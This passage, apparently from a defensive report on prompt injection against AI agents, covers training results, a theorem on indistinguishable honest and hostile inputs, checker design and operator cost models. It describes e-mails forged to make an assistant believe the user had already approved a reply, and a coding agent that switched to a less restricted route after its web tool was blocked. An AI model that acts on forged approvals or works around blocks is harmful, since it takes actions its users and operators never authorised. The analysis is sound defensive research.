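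In the third step, let $q_i$ be the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token at position $i$, given the clean history $h_i$. The copy in training, $p_\theta$, sees either the clean history or the injected one, $\tilde h_i$, and training minimises

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i')\big), \qquad h_i' \in \{h_i, \tilde h_i\}.$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The target is the same with and without the injection, so the model learns to act as if the injection were absent. The legitimate instructions appear in both versions, so training does not push the model to ignore them.

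The table shows the results on *AgentDyn*, in per cent.

| Model and training | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 61.7 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Gemma, SecAlign++ | 45.6 | 46.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemma, RAISED | 60.0 | 55.5 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron, none | 25.0 | 19.6 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron, SecAlign++ | 22.2 | 20.7 | 7.8 |
| Nemotron, RAISED | 25.0 | 25.4 | 1.9 |

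For Gemma, both RAISED and SecAlign++ stopped nearly all the attacks, but only SecAlign++ greatly reduced the number of tasks the model completed. That loss therefore came from how the SecAlign++ model was trained and was not necessary for robustness. However, the attacks were static, and RAISED trains a model to reproduce its old behaviour, including its mistakes. If the model would have accepted a false approval before training, RAISED does nothing in particular to stop it from accepting one afterwards.

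### Forged permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper is mainly about false approvals. They had one model write e-mails to get an assistant to send a reply when its user had asked only for something like a summary. The writing model could revise each e-mail after seeing how the assistant responded, but it could not use typical injection phrases or give the assistant direct orders.

The original e-mails worked in 0.67% of cases, but after revision the attack worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The successful e-mails mostly made it appear that the user had already given permission, and the assistant treated that claim as the user's own instruction. The same e-mails also worked without changes against other models, with success rates from 63.3% for GPT-5.4 to 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

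The test favoured the attacker. The assistant had instructions to send replies directly when that seemed appropriate, without asking the user, which ruled out the simplest way to check a claimed permission. The attacker also knew those instructions. The 96.7% is best read as a measure of how poorly these models judge a claim from its text alone, and a product that asks the user before sending should do better.

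A filter that reads only the e-mail has even less information. The study used 4,200 pairs of e-mails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that someone had authorised the assistant to act, and the other said only that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors could barely tell them apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This isn't surprising, because whether the claim is false depends on what the user said, which the detectors never saw.

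### Two situations that look the same

Suppose an e-mail asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The approval may be real, but an attacker could write exactly the same e-mail. An agent with no other evidence has to treat both cases alike.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a short theorem. Let $o$ be everything the agent can observe when it decides, including its history, its memory and the results of any checks. Let $w^+$ be the honest situation and $w^-$ the hostile one, and suppose that both produce the same $o$. If the agent pays the refund with probability $p$ after seeing $o$, then

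$$\underbrace{P(\text{pays} \mid w^-)}_{p} + \underbrace{P(\text{refuses} \mid w^+)}_{1-p} = 1.$$

The rate of paying the attacker and the rate of refusing a genuine refund always add up to one. An agent that never pays refuses every genuine refund of this kind, one that always pays also pays the attacker every time, and one that pays half the time makes each mistake half the time. A more intelligent model can't lower the total, because it sees the same inputs in both cases.

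The theorem assumes that the two observations are identical, that the attacker can produce the hostile one, and that there is a settled answer about which action is right in each case. It doesn't prove that such pairs exist in any particular product. The paper's title says that agents "may always fall" for injections, which depends on the further claim that some unverifiable pairs will always remain. The paper argues for this claim informally, on the grounds that attackers can invent endless situations and each kind of check covers only some of them. That is plausible for an assistant that handles anything a user asks, but much less so for one that only pays invoices to known suppliers.

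Filtering can't separate the two cases. A filter $F$ that receives the same text produces the same text, so if $o(w^+) = o(w^-)$, then

$$F(o(w^+)) = F(o(w^-)).$$

Filtering can even make an honest e-mail indistinguishable from an attacker's. Suppose the honest e-mail includes an approval number that the attacker could not have known. A filter that keeps only the amount and the payee removes that number, so the agent can no longer use it to tell the two e-mails apart.

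### Checking a claim somewhere else

A separate source can help the agent tell the honest case from the hostile one because it adds information the attacker doesn't control. If the agent looks up the refund in the company's expense system, it finds an approval in the honest case and none in the hostile one. The agent's observations are then no longer identical, so the theorem no longer applies. SPILLWAY's destination check works similarly, by comparing an account number with the user's payment history.

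To verify a suspicious e-mail, an agent needs a source that is independent of the attacker. Calling a number in the e-mail adds nothing, and neither does searching a mailbox where the attacker could have planted a second message. Limiting the agent's inputs can also prevent such checks. If an agent can read only the newest e-mail, an attacker has fewer places to plant an attack, but the agent can't compare a new invoice with last year's.

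The user is often the best source, but not after they stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent accept 93% of approval requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often people approve something dangerous. But Anthropic also reports that people stop looking closely after enough requests, and it built an automatic checker to take over most of these decisions.

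The checker is a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see tool results or the agent's own explanations. Anthropic tried other combinations on a set of cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted:

| What the checker reads | Result |
|---|---|
| User's messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus tool results and the agent's text | Caught fewer of the unwanted actions |
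| Tool calls only | Missed the fewest, but blocked things users had plainly asked for |

Withholding tool results from the checker helped, but withholding the user's messages hurt. An attacker can write tool results but normally can't write the user's messages, so who wrote the text was a better guide to what to withhold than how much text there was. Without tool results, though, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up.

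In tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted, for example by treating a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite a shared history. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's agents made the same kind of mistake when they weren't given earlier requests that showed what the user had allowed.

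### Other routes to the same place

Limits can also fail because an agent works around them. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports an August finding that a coding agent switched to a less restricted route when its web tool failed.

Agents are supposed to be persistent, because a programming agent that gave up at the first error would be of little use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents this persistence as a feature: the program blocks a risky action "while Claude looks for another route". This is safe only if the other route faces the same check. The program's code stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Each refusal also includes an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the block, but the agent may not follow it.

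A limit therefore has to cover every route to the same result. If an operator wants to keep an agent away from unknown websites, removing the web tool isn't enough when the agent can run commands that download pages. The operator has to block those sites for the whole machine or for the account the agent uses. Similarly, an agent without an e-mail tool can still send a message through a web form, and one that can't open a customer's file may find the same data in a report. Least privilege is usually expressed as a list of permitted tools, but a list of what the agent can reach and change would describe the risk better.

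Telling the agent why something is blocked may also help. An agent that receives only an error can't tell whether the tool is broken or the operator has forbidden the page, and it should try another route only if the tool is broken. *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026), written by the developer of a screening tool, reports that an explained refusal kept an agent from trying another route, while a plain error did not.

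This is weak evidence, because it comes from a few informal trials by someone promoting the tool. The same developer couldn't reproduce the August attack in eight attempts without the tool, so the trials don't show that the tool would have stopped it. Eight failures are also compatible with an attack that works up to about 31% of the time. Still, explaining a refusal takes one sentence, and an operator can do it alongside a block that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

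### When reading is worth the risk

The two-world argument shows that some errors are unavoidable, but an operator also needs to know how often each one happens and what it costs. Suppose that reading a page is worth $g$ if the page is honest. A share $h$ of pages are hostile, the agent obeys a hostile page with probability $q$, and obeying costs $L$. A hostile page that the agent resists is worth nothing. The average value of reading a page is then

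$$V = (1-h)\,g - h\,q\,L.$$

With invented values of $g = 10$, $h = 1\%$ and $q = 5\%$, reading the page is worth $9.9 - 2.5 = 7.4$ on average if the loss is 5,000. If the loss is 50,000, reading is worth $9.9 - 25 = -15.1$, so the agent would do better not to read the page, which is worth zero. The two options are equal at a loss of 19,800.

The operator can also avoid the larger loss by restricting what the agent can do while still letting it read the page. Suppose the operator removes the agent's access to payments, which limits the loss from an attack to 1,000. The user now has to make payments by hand, which lowers the value of an honest page from 10 to 7. Reading is then worth $6.93 - 0.5$, or about 6.4. If the original loss was 5,000, this is slightly worse than leaving the agent its full permissions. If it was 50,000, removing access to payments makes reading worthwhile when it otherwise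 would not be.

Reduced permissions also make the answer less sensitive to $q$, the number operators know least about. For Claude Fable 5.1, the measured rate ranged from 0.1% to about 57%, depending on the attacker and the setting. The table shows the average value of reading a page at each of those rates and at 5%.

| Permissions | Obeys 0.1% | Obeys 5% | Obeys 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, loss of 5,000 | 9.9 | 7.4 | −18.6 |
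| Full, loss of 50,000 | 9.4 | −15.1 | −275.1 |
| Reduced, loss of 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 1.2 |

With full permissions, whether the agent should read depends almost entirely on which attacker it faces. With reduced permissions, reading is worthwhile in all three columns. A filter that cut $q$ from 5% to 0.5% would also bring the value at a loss of 50,000 back up to 7.4, if it removed nothing useful. But an attacker who learns to get past the filter can raise $q$ again, though not $L$.

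The operator has to make sure the permission is really gone. If the agent has no payment tool but can still log in to the bank through its browser, the loss is 50,000 again, while the value of an honest page is still only 7. Reading is then worth −18.1, which is worse than if the operator had removed nothing.
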